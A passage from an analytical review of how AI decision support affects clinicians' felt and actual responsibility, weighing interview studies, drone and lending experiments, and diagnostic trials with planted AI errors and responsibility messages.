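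Janhonen and colleagues add that when a system presented as decision support actually replaces human judgement, it is impossible to define and assign responsibility for the consequences. This goes too far, because the clinician, the hospital and the maker can each still answer for their part. More practically, Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop guidelines and a digital tool called Vera, which help organisations map who is responsible for what when they introduce a decision-support system.

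### The cost of overruling

Time pressure favours following the program only if that is quicker than overruling it. Suppose that accepting a finding of "no clot" takes a few seconds, while overruling it takes fifteen minutes because the physician must telephone a radiologist and write a note. A physician who doubts the program's findings on six scans in a shift would need an hour and a half to overrule them all. She might accept most of them even if she thought she was the better judge.

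Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023) argue in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care* that overruling an AI system can also be morally risky for a physician. Because the system is arguably the most advanced support available, she has an initial moral reason to follow it, and could justify departing from it only on solid independent grounds. In an intensive care unit, for example, a system may warn that a patient's circulation is about to fail. The physician has to act quickly and often cannot find such grounds at the bedside. If she then overrules the system, she takes a moral risk that she cannot justify at the time.

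Pozzi and van den Hoven conclude that physicians in this position are "de facto fully epistemically and morally dependent" on the system. "Fully" seems too strong, since a physician can often see whether a patient is pale or struggling to breathe. But they point out that she has to give reasons for overruling the system and usually none for following it, which affects her behaviour even when she has some evidence of her own. The defensive decisions that Grote and Berens describe arise for much the same reason.

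This asymmetry makes the rival explanations hard to separate. A physician may follow the system because explaining herself takes time, because she fears blame, or because she accepts that it is the better source and that her own reasons are too weak to outweigh it. An experimenter could distinguish the first two from the third by requiring a written reason for every decision, including decisions to follow the system. If physicians then overruled the system more often, the unequal burden of explanation must have been deterring them.

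Clinicians' own reports may not settle which explanation is right. Janhonen and colleagues describe a randomised study from 2023 in which AI assistance improved diagnosis overall, but nearly half of the errors that clinicians made while using it were associated with its misleading effect. All the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. This is a little surprising on the self-protection view, because a clinician looking for an excuse would have reason to say that the AI had misled her. But these clinicians may have had nothing to excuse. The result fits perceived authority and simple inattention about equally well.

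### Opioid risk scores

All three explanations apply to opioid prescribing, where doctors have to judge whether to believe their patients. Opioids relieve severe pain but are addictive, and some AI systems predict a patient's risk of misusing them. Pozzi and van den Hoven report that such systems are often considered more credible than the patient by default, which leads physicians to neglect or unjustifiably dismiss the patient's account. Pozzi had developed the point in an earlier article on testimonial injustice, the wrong of unfairly denying someone credibility.

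In a hypothetical case, a woman with severe back pain tells her physician that she has always taken her tablets as prescribed. He is inclined to believe her, but the screen shows a high risk of misuse, so he refuses the prescription and tells her that the system has flagged her.

Pozzi and van den Hoven would say he refuses because of the authority he attributes to the system. If they are right, he has given it authority outside its domain, since a person can be both in severe pain and at high risk of misusing the drug that relieves it. The score might be a reason to prescribe fewer tablets or see her again sooner, but it is a poor reason to stop listening to her, especially as she may be able to explain what raised it.

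But the physician might also refuse even though he believes her. If he prescribes against a high score and she takes an overdose, the score will be in her record and he will have to explain why he disregarded it. He is much less likely to have to explain anything if he refuses and she goes home in pain. He may also refuse because he has only ten minutes for the appointment, and a proper conversation about her pain and her past prescriptions would take forty.

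We cannot tell from the record on opioid scores which of these accounts is right. Pozzi and van den Hoven wrote a short commentary, not a study of how physicians respond to scores, and a refusal looks the same whether the physician acts from belief, fear or haste. Their claim is also about whom physicians believe. A physician could believe the score over his patient and still regard the refusal as entirely his own decision.

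Researchers could test these explanations by asking physicians how likely they think it is that the patient is telling the truth, before and after they see the score. If physicians defer to the score because they see it as an authority, their answer should change. If they are protecting themselves, they may refuse the prescription without changing their opinion of the patient. Researchers could also study cases in which the score is low but the physician has doubts. A physician who defers to the score should then prescribe, whereas one who is mainly worried about blame may still find it safer to refuse. If longer appointments made physicians follow high scores less often without changing their opinion of the system, lack of time would be the better explanation.

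## How felt responsibility is measured and what the studies find

Interviews are the simplest way to find out whether clinicians feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI. Several groups of researchers have conducted them, with similar results. Clinicians insist that they are responsible, and some add that it may not feel that way.

### What clinicians say in interviews

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI functions of Amboss, a medical reference service. They used it to look for diagnoses they might have overlooked or to check an opinion they had already formed. The doctors agreed strongly that a doctor cannot transfer her responsibility to a language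 model, and that "The LLM said so" does not justify a clinical decision.

The trainees also described relief, because an outside perspective made decisions feel easier. Several thought this gap between how responsible they felt and how responsible they were could mislead them. Seven of the 17 worried that doctors who use AI might feel less responsible or hand decisions over to it. "It could be that you feel less responsible as a doctor", one said. Five of those seven also said that responsibility stays with the doctor, which is consistent with their worry because felt responsibility can differ from actual responsibility.

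Some of this relief may be justified. In the worked example of a physician and an algorithm whose errors are independent, their agreement raised the chance that she was right from 80% to 97%. A doctor who feels calmer for this reason is not disowning the decision. A chatbot's agreement may be weaker evidence because, as one trainee pointed out, the AI tends to give the answer that a leading question suggests.

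The relief also doesn't prove that the trainees saw AI as an epistemic authority. Twelve had caught it inventing facts or sources or contradicting itself, and those who discussed uncertain cases generally trusted experienced colleagues more than AI. One trainee said that a hospital doctor can just call a senior physician, whereas in general practice "you're on your own" and more inclined to ask AI. This trainee may have valued AI mainly because it was available.

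*Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (Ancillotti, Grauman and colleagues, 2025) interviewed ten specialists from six European countries in 2023 and early 2024. These doctors had less experience to draw on and mostly talked about future or hypothetical uses of AI. Most said responsibility would stay with doctors and their teams. One from the Netherlands added that doctors have to decide whether an AI system is good enough and cannot leave this to the company that sells it. But a French doctor predicted that with a "bot" involved it would be "very difficult to feel as responsible as they are today".

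Another answer from the Netherlands was that nobody is to blame when a well-tested model gets a case wrong, since no model is always right and the doctor can explain this to the patient beforehand. This differs from disowning the decision, because the doctor denies blame but still takes on the task of explaining the risk.

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 staff of one National Health Service trust in the West Midlands of England, including software developers and administrators. Twenty-eight said that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 said that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 said both. One doctor acknowledged signing the treatment orders but asked, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

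The English study provides the weakest evidence of the three about felt responsibility. Its figures mostly concern who *should* answer for an outcome, and a developer's opinion that clinicians should doesn't show how responsible any clinician feels. The German study provides the strongest evidence, because the trainees used AI in their work and described relief they had felt. But the remarks about feeling less responsible were mostly worries about doctors in general.

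### Why stated norms do not reveal conduct

A doctor who says "I make the decision" is stating a norm, which she may sincerely accept and still forget when eleven patients are waiting. Similarly, most drivers would agree that people should keep to the speed limit, but we can infer little from that about how fast they drive.

A doctor being interviewed also has a reason to state the norm, because saying that she lets the AI decide would mean admitting to a professional failing. In the German study, the interviewer was training in general practice, and some participants knew the researchers professionally. Dreher and colleagues name social desirability, the wish to give answers that others will approve of, as a possible limit on their findings. In the English study, 15 people spoke in focus groups, some of which mixed junior and senior staff, and Nouis and colleagues think this may have discouraged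 dissent.

People may also be wrong about what they do. One German trainee said they would "never simply adopt" an answer from AI, but a suggestion can change a doctor's mind without the doctor noticing. Three of the trainees did acknowledge cases in which AI had strongly influenced them or threatened to.

Records of what clinicians do can help with part of this. An administrator in the English study said that staff there log every AI recommendation and whether anyone overrides it. Researchers could learn from such a log that a clinician accepted 98% of the recommendations, but not whether she considered those decisions her own. She might have checked every recommendation and accepted the 98% she found correct.

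*Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022) came closer to combining the two kinds of evidence. Fourteen physicians in Germany predicted which kidney transplants would have problems within 90 days, with and without an AI system, and then gave interviews. The system outperformed the physicians, but their predictions did not improve when they could see its output. Copying its output should have improved their predictions, so they probably relied considerably on their own judgement. In the interviews, they said that responsibility lies with the attending physician. They also wanted the system as confirmation or a safety net, and one compared it to a person sitting beside her.

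Here the physicians' statements seem to match their behaviour. But they were making predictions in a study, with time to think, and many had years of experience with such patients. They may also have relied on their own judgement because they doubted the system, which would make them poor examples of clinicians who believe premise 1.

### How experiments measure responsibility

The most direct measure is a self-rating, in which participants say how much they agree with a statement such as "I was responsible for the crash", usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants may take "responsible" to refer to cause, blame or duty. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by asking separately about cause, foresight and blame.

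In other experiments, participants divide responsibility between themselves and a partner, often with a slider on which 50 means equal shares. This method suits decisions that two parties worked on together, but the answer depends on the partner as well as on the participant.

Suppose a clinician privately rates her own responsibility for an error at 6 out of 10. If she also gives a colleague 6, her share on the slider is 50. If she gives an AI only 3, because she doubts that software can be responsible for anything, her share is 67, although she feels just as responsible. Her share could even rise while her felt responsibility falls. If she rated herself 5 and the AI 2, it would be 71.

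Both methods depend on what people are willing to say, so psychologists also use implicit measures, in which they never mention responsibility to participants. The best known is temporal binding. A participant presses a key, a tone sounds a fraction of a second later, and she estimates the delay between them. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they press the key voluntarily than when something else moves their finger. Researchers therefore take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action.

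For example, the real delay might be 400 milliseconds. If a participant estimates it at 300 on average when she chooses which key to press, and at 350 when a program chooses for her, a researcher would infer that the program weakened her sense of agency. She can hardly adjust her estimates to look conscientious, because she doesn't know which estimates would make her look that way.

A shorter estimate may not reflect agency, because people also tend to perceive a shorter delay when they merely believe that one event caused another. A sense of agency also differs from felt responsibility. John, who pressed what he took for a light switch, might have a strong sense of having started the treadmill and still rightly feel that he was not to blame. Temporal binding is also hard to apply to the emergency physician, since the method needs an outcome that follows almost immediately, and her patient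 had time to go home before he fell gravely ill.

### Studies in which felt responsibility falls

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, asked military cadets to play drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets made these decisions without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with a more conservative one. In the morally difficult trials the AI influenced their decisions, and they reported less responsibility with either AI than without one.

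The cadets reported less responsibility with AI than without it, and their implicit sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult trials than in the others. Because these are different comparisons, they do not show that AI strengthened implicit agency while weakening reported responsibility. A cadet might have felt more strongly that she was acting whenever lives were at stake, whether or not an AI was advising her.

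The fall in reported responsibility is the closest experimental evidence here for the physician's reaction, because it compares deciding with and without AI support. The cause is unclear. The cadets may have thought that the AI judged the situation better than they could, or they may have welcomed anything that could share the blame. Both versions of the AI lowered reported responsibility, but this does not rule out self-protection, since even a conservative AI, which cannot excuse an attack, can excuse holding fire. Cadets are also learning to act on orders, and may pass responsibility upwards more readily than physicians would.

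*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an AI can restrict people's choices before they feel less responsible. In this preregistered experiment, 274 participants recruited online each watched ten videos from a delivery drone. Whenever the drone ran into trouble, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

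In the first nine rounds, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a bad outcome to judge. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Those with a single option agreed less than those with two, four or six, and the groups that had a choice did not differ significantly from one another.

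Participants with one option also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have foreseen or understood it. Their answers correspond to the two conditions that philosophers set for moral responsibility, control and knowledge.

These results count somewhat against the idea that people feel less responsible in proportion to how much of the judging an AI does. An AI that rules out four of six actions has done much of the judging, yet people with two options did not feel significantly less responsible than people with all six. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, having only one option seems to have been what mattered. Someone in that position resembles the physician whose hospital requires her to discharge every patient with a "no clot" result, and both have an excuse that does not depend on the AI's knowledge.

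The experiment also shows that people can feel more responsible without having more control. In the last round, no available action could have saved the drone, yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer people "pseudo-choices". A hospital could do something similar with an override button that nobody has time to use, and clinicians might then continue to feel responsible for decisions they have little control over.

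Participants rated the AI and its developer about equally responsible for the crash. The researchers conclude that people treated the AI as a moral agent, but the ratings don't establish this. Participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", and a person could say the same of faulty brakes without considering them moral agents. The paper's abstract also reports that these ratings did not differ between groups, but its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

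The drone experiment had no condition without the AI, so it cannot show whether AI support in itself lowers felt responsibility. It shows how having a choice affects felt responsibility, and most assistive systems in medicine leave the clinician a choice.

### Studies in which the human takes more of the responsibility

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found an effect in the opposite direction. In four experiments, they asked 1,801 online participants to imagine a team that processed loan applications, made up of either a person and an AI system or two people. They told participants that the team had made an error, but not which member had made it. In some versions the participant was on the team, and in others the participant judged an employee.

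Participants answered on sliders from 0 to 100. These were the average scores for the human in question:

| Experiment | Participants | The team's error | Whose responsibility | Beside an AI | Beside a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant's | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | An employee's | 64.59 | 51.42 | 13.17 |
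| 2 | (same) | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | The participant's | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | An employee's | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| 4 | (same) | Discriminatory lending | The participant's | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |

A summary table in the paper gives the largest difference as 14.17. This is probably a typo for 13.17, because the overall effect for the second experiment, 12.15, is exactly the average of 13.17 and 11.13.

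In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human who worked beside an AI, even when they were judging themselves. The result changed little whether the error left clients with loans they could not afford or only forced another team to work overtime. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, so readers cannot check whether they changed their analyses after seeing the results. But they have published the data, and the effect is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in four samples.

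The meaning of the effect depends on what the ends of the scale represent. In the last three experiments, the slider ran between the human and the partner, so a higher score meant a larger share of the responsibility. A participant could have moved it towards herself because she felt more responsible, or because she thought an AI could bear less responsibility than a colleague. In the second case, her own feeling may not have changed, as the example of the clinician showed.

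The first experiment comes closer to measuring felt responsibility, because its slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible". The difference was smallest in this experiment and only just significant (p = 0.036). The scale is still not entirely clear, since the researchers describe it as dividing responsibility between the participant and the partner.

Responsibility scores in the first experiment varied more when participants acted alongside an AI than alongside a person, with standard deviations of 33 and 24 points. Placing the slider at random would have produced a standard deviation of about 29. Some participants alongside an AI therefore probably took nearly all the responsibility while others took very little, so some may well have disowned the error even though the average rose.

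### Why the human's share rises

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy, the degree to which someone seems free to act on their own choices. An AI works within limits that people set, so participants may see the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. In the second experiment, participants compared the two partners' autonomy on another set of sliders. They rated the human's autonomy at about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another person.

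They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Perceived autonomy accounted for 5.33 of the 12.15 points, or about 44%. This supports their explanation only moderately. They did not vary the AI's autonomy, and they asked about it right after responsibility, with the same kind of slider between the same two partners. Someone who had just moved one slider towards the human might move the next one the same way to be consistent. Participants in that experiment also judged an employee, so the analysis does not show why people take more responsibility themselves.

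The other two experiments tested other explanations for the effect. The third tested whether people who fear that AI will replace them accept blame to show that they matter. Participants felt no significantly greater threat to their self-worth beside an AI, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The fourth tested whether the effect arises because an AI seems to have less of a mind than a person. Participants rated the AI's mind lower by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

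In the fourth experiment, participants gave themselves about 8 points less responsibility than an employee called Jo when the partner was an AI, and about 10 points less when the partner was a person. The researchers say that their effect overrides people's tendency to protect themselves, but it would be more accurate to say that the two tendencies add up, because people were still easier on themselves than on Jo.

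The researchers also hold that participants had no good reason to depart from an even split, since nothing in the story indicated which partner caused the error. That supports splitting causal responsibility evenly, but Faas and colleagues note that on most philosophical accounts only humans can be moral agents. If so, an AI that caused half the error cannot bear half the moral responsibility, and participants who assigned the human more than half may have been reasoning well.

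### How far the results can be reconciled

The experiments compare different things:

| Experiment | What varied | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | AI support or none | Their own responsibility | Lower with AI |
| Faas and colleagues | Number of options the AI left | Their own responsibility | Lower with one option |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI partner or human partner | Mostly the human's share | Higher with AI |

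The findings from the cadets and the imagined bank could both be true of the same person, because the effect of AI on felt responsibility depends on what it is compared with. As an invented example, suppose a clinician would rate her responsibility for a bad outcome at 8 out of 10 if she had decided alone, 6 if an AI had helped her, and 5 if a colleague had. An experiment that compared the AI's help with working alone would find that AI lowers felt responsibility, while one that compared it with a colleague's help would find that AI raises it.

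The relevant comparison for the emergency physician depends on what the lung-clot program replaced. If she used to read night-time scans herself, the result from the cadets is the better guide, and she may now feel less responsible. If a radiologist used to read them but no longer works nights, the result from the imagined bank is more relevant, and she might feel more responsible because she no longer shares the decision with another doctor.

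The experiments also differ in what participants did. The cadets and the drone overseers made simulated decisions, while participants in the bank experiments only read about an error. A participant who imagines that her team has discriminated against applicants is in much the same position as a doctor in an interview. She can say how responsible she ought to be without having been busy, tempted or wrong. This may partly explain why the results of the bank experiments match what clinicians say, while the cadets' answers match what some clinicians fear.

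An AI might also seem knowledgeable without seeming autonomous. The lung-clot program might read scans better than any emergency physician and still choose nothing, since it analyses whatever images it receives. A physician who sees it this way could accept premise 1, that the program is better placed to know, but reject premise 3, that the decision is therefore not hers. If people assign responsibility mainly to whoever seems free to decide, as the bank experiments suggest, she could easily accept that the program knows more than she does and still feel responsible for sending the patient home.

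This would weaken the explanation from perceived authority, because believing that the program knows more than she does would not be enough to make her disown a decision. She would also have to see the program as having made it. "The system cleared him" describes the program as making the decision, whereas "the scan showed no clot" does not describe the scan that way.

### Whether any study varied perceived authority

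A direct test of the explanation would vary how knowledgeable an AI seems and measure how responsible people feel. The cadet experiment instead varied whether there was an AI and how aggressive it was, the drone experiment varied the number of options, and the bank experiments varied the partner. In the fourth bank experiment, participants answered questions about the AI's ability to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans, but not about whether it was more likely than a person to be right about a loan.

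*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying perceived authority, though it did not measure responsibility. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers that mostly went against the usual view, from other people on a video call, from an AI that gave only its answer, or from an AI that added a sentence or two of ethical justification. Both AIs were in fact recordings in a robotic voice. The AI that gave reasons swayed participants significantly more than the one that did not, and about as much as the group on the call did.

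In interviews afterwards, people who had heard the AI's reasons often described it as logical and well informed about ethics. Some of those who had heard only its answers called it a soulless machine or said it needed more training. The reasons therefore seem to have raised the AI's perceived authority, although the researchers used the interviews as illustrations and did not analyse them systematically. One participant who had heard the reasons agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did and admitted that its answer had been something of a hint, but still felt that "the authorship was mine".

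This is only one person's response to an imaginary dilemma, with no real victim to answer to. But it shows that someone can regard an AI as the better source, use its hint and still accept responsibility for the decision.

The AI's reasons may even have helped this participant do so. On the video call, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from those they wrote privately, so many must have gone along with the group without agreeing. With the AI that gave reasons, the figure was under 3%, so people seem to have adopted its view as their own. Venerina and colleagues also cite 2023 research by Krügel and colleagues, in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated how much it had influenced them.

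If clinicians react in the same way, an AI that explains itself could make them more likely to defer to it and less likely to disown the decision, because they would adopt its reasons and then sincerely describe the decision as theirs. The emergency physician saw only "no clot", with no reasoning to adopt, which may have made it easier for her to treat the decision as the program's. This is speculation, since people may respond differently to a moral argument than to a finding about a scan. A study of how displayed reasoning affects perceived authority could test this by also asking clinicians how responsible they felt.

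These experiments recruited cadets and members of the public, not clinicians. The physicians with kidney patients did use an AI system, but the researchers learned about their sense of responsibility only from interviews, so the direct evidence about clinicians is limited to what they say.

To fill this gap, researchers could give clinicians the same scans and the same output from a program, telling half of them that the program reads such scans better than physicians do and the other half that it reads them slightly worse. Each clinician would then rate her own responsibility on a scale that lets her rate herself higher without rating the program lower. The researchers, not the clinicians, would have to decide who uses the program, because people who see AI as able to bear responsibility may be more inclined to use it, as Tontrup and Sprigman found with the dictator game.

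Clinicians who believe the program is better will also follow it more often. If the researchers looked only at those who followed wrong advice, they would be comparing different kinds of people, since a clinician who follows a program she considers inferior probably has little confidence in her own reading. They could avoid this problem by choosing scans so unclear that nearly everyone accepts the program's result, whatever they have heard about it. If clinicians who thought the program superior then felt just as responsible for a missed clot as those who thought it inferior, perceived authority would be a poor explanation of why clinicians disown decisions.

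## What happens when clinicians are told that the decision is theirs

Interviews show what clinicians say about responsibility, but not how often they adopt wrong advice. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in the advice and leaving the decision to the clinician.

### Wrong advice to doctors who keep the final say

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of this kind with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also use conventional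 diagnostic resources. Twenty-two doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other 22, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. They looked at the diagnoses the doctor considered, the evidence she gave for and against them, and the next steps she proposed.

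| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Only half of the second group's cases came with wrong advice, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice the average. If these doctors did as well as the other group on the other three cases, they ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is a serious loss, although they still got most of these cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors may never have read the advice.

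The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap between the two groups may not be due entirely to harm from bad advice. Sound advice may have raised the first group's scores, which would account for part of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so bad advice probably does harm as well as failing to help.

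These studies measure automation bias, and a doctor can follow wrong advice while considering the diagnosis entirely her own. But they show that being formally in charge, even with training to check the advice, does not reliably keep her from following it when it is wrong.

### An assistant or an expert

A program's early record may affect how readily clinicians follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to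 45.5%.

This result fits an explanation based on perceived authority, because the inexperienced readers had the best reason to think that the system knew more than they did. But they were also the least able to recognise a wrong suggestion. Everyone saw the same ten correct suggestions, so the study cannot show how much the system's record contributed to the result. A second group whose system made mistakes from the start would have helped to measure this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which early mistakes made people sceptical of a system's later advice.

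An experimenter could also introduce the same program to some clinicians as an assistant and to others as an expert. But "assistant" can describe a role or a level of ability. A professor's research assistant may know more statistics than the professor. If clinicians followed the "assistant" less often, they might have thought it knew less, or they might have taken the word as a reminder that the decision was theirs.

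Varying the two messages separately would be clearer. In the experiment proposed earlier, clinicians hear that the program reads scans either better or worse than physicians do. Half of each group could also read that they alone decide. This would test the prediction that a label has the least effect on clinicians who think the program is far better than they are.

### Four messages about responsibility

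Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested the effect of telling doctors who is responsible for a diagnosis. They recruited licensed hospital doctors through a Chinese online research platform. After excluding nine who failed attention checks, they analysed the answers of 96, in four groups of 24.

The ten vignettes came from the question bank of the Chinese medical licensing examination, and two experts judged five of them easy and five difficult. A doctor first read her group's statement about responsibility. For each vignette she then made an initial diagnosis, rated her confidence from 1 to 7, and saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. She could revise her diagnosis and rate her confidence again only if the two diagnoses differed.

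The trial's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, paraphrases the messages:

| Group | Message to the doctors | Final accuracy | P value against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | The doctor alone is responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI was involved | 59.6% | .93 |
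| Equal responsibility | The doctor and the AI system share responsibility equally | 49.6% | .07 |
| Dynamic responsibility | When the two disagree, the doctor should verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision | 71.7% | .004 |

Ten percentage points correspond to one vignette, so the average doctor got about six right in the control group, five with equal responsibility, and seven with reminders.

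Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no visible difference. This is only weak evidence that a label alone changes little. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9 points worse than the control group to 9.8 points better, so the statement could have helped or harmed in almost one case in ten. Also, if these doctors resemble the clinicians in the interview studies, most of the control group already assumed that the final diagnosis was their responsibility, so being told this could hardly have changed how doctors behaved.

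The equal-responsibility message contradicts that assumption, so it was more likely to have an effect. The group that received it was less accurate than the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It was also less accurate than the full-responsibility group (P = .047), though that difference would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons between groups. If the effect is real, telling clinicians that they share responsibility with an AI could reduce their accuracy more than telling them that they are fully responsible could improve it.

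Even then, the reason would be unclear. Perhaps doctors who share responsibility check less carefully. Or they may have taken the message to imply that the program was good enough to be given half the responsibility, which would make it seem more authoritative. The published accounts also differ on who shared responsibility with the doctors. The protocol names the AI system, whereas Liu and Wu write that the statements set the boundary between clinicians and the algorithm's developers. A doctor could reasonably react differently to the two, because a company, unlike a program, can be held accountable for an error.

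Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, so they offer responsibility diffusion only as a plausible explanation. Their closest measure was credit, and doctors in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups were less inclined to attribute the diagnoses entirely to themselves. Taking credit for a diagnosis differs from answering for it, but this result does not support the idea that the reminders worked by making doctors feel that the decision was more their own.

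The researchers also asked doctors about their trust in AI before the tasks, so they could have checked whether the full-responsibility statement had the least effect on those who trusted AI most, as perceived authority would predict. The article reports no such comparison, and groups of 24 would probably have been too small for it. Doctors varied so much that, even between whole groups, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 13 points or more.

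### What the reminders did

The reminder group's advantage over the control group is the firmest result, because it would remain significant after a correction for six comparisons. However, according to the protocol, the doctors in the reminder group also saw the AI's confidence level, although the article describes the allocation of responsibility as the only difference between the groups. A doctor who sees high confidence for one patient and low confidence for another has a reason to treat the two recommendations differently, however responsible she feels.

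Displayed confidence might also explain an odd pattern in the revisions. The reminder group and the equal-responsibility group both revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups. They did not differ significantly from each other in how often they revised or in their initial accuracy, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. Suppose two doctors each start with six correct diagnoses and revise two. One corrects two wrong diagnoses and finishes with eight right. The other changes a right diagnosis to a wrong one, and a wrong one to another wrong one, and finishes with five. Doctors who can see when the AI is unsure have a better chance of making revisions like the first doctor's.

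Liu and Wu suggest that reminders at the moment of disagreement encourage cross-checking and may reduce automation bias. But they do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right on the ten vignettes, or how doctors responded to right and wrong advice separately. If the model was usually right, a group could improve by following its advice more often, without checking anything. The experiment therefore suggests that the intervention as a whole improved accuracy on these cases, but does not show whether it helped doctors resist bad advice.

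To isolate the effect of the reminder, researchers could show everyone the AI's confidence. After a disagreement, one group would see "please check this again", and another would see the same words followed by a sentence about responsibility. Some recommendations should contain planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial.

The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the session length as about ten minutes. That leaves less than a minute for each vignette, including the AI's rationale. A prompt to check again may help someone answering that quickly more than it would help a doctor who has already thought hard about a patient.

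The trial's records leave some questions open. Liu and Wu registered it only after it had finished, and a notice in their article therefore advises readers to assess claims about the primary outcomes carefully, although the editor thought the risk of bias was low. They had also preregistered a plan elsewhere, before data collection according to the article but before formal analysis according to the protocol. The register dates the first enrolment to 1 December 2025, before the ethics approval on 27 December, though this may be a slip. The article describes simple randomisation, which would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 attempts. Perhaps the platform kept recruiting until every group was full. These problems don't show that the results are wrong, but they are a reason to want another team to repeat the experiment.

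### The confidence figures

Liu and Wu also report that the reminders improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They convert each confidence rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and code the final diagnosis as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Their calibration score is the absolute difference between the two, so lower is better. A doctor with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.2 if she is right and 0.8 if she is wrong. The reminder group's average was 0.040.

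That figure is implausible if it comes from individual cases. The group's doctors got 28.3% of their diagnoses wrong. Even if they were completely certain of every correct diagnosis, an average of 0.040 would require an average confidence of only 0.14 in the wrong ones (0.040/0.283). On the original scale, their average confidence in diagnoses they had just submitted as final would have been below 2 out of 7.

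Liu and Wu may instead have averaged each doctor's ten ratings and compared the result with the share of cases she got right. This is more believable, but 0.040 is still very low. Accuracy within the group had a standard deviation of 0.105, so if all the doctors had been about equally confident, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy would have been around 0.08 or more. For the gap to be only 0.040, each doctor would need a rather good idea of how many cases she herself got right.

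The numbers fit best if the calculation kept the sign, so that one doctor's overconfidence cancels out another's underconfidence. The calibration scores then vary by roughly as much as one would expect from the variation in accuracy. On this reading, adding a group's accuracy to its calibration score gives its average confidence:

| Group | Final accuracy | Reported calibration | Implied average confidence |
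|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 | 0.742 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 | 0.789 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 | 0.879 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.757 |

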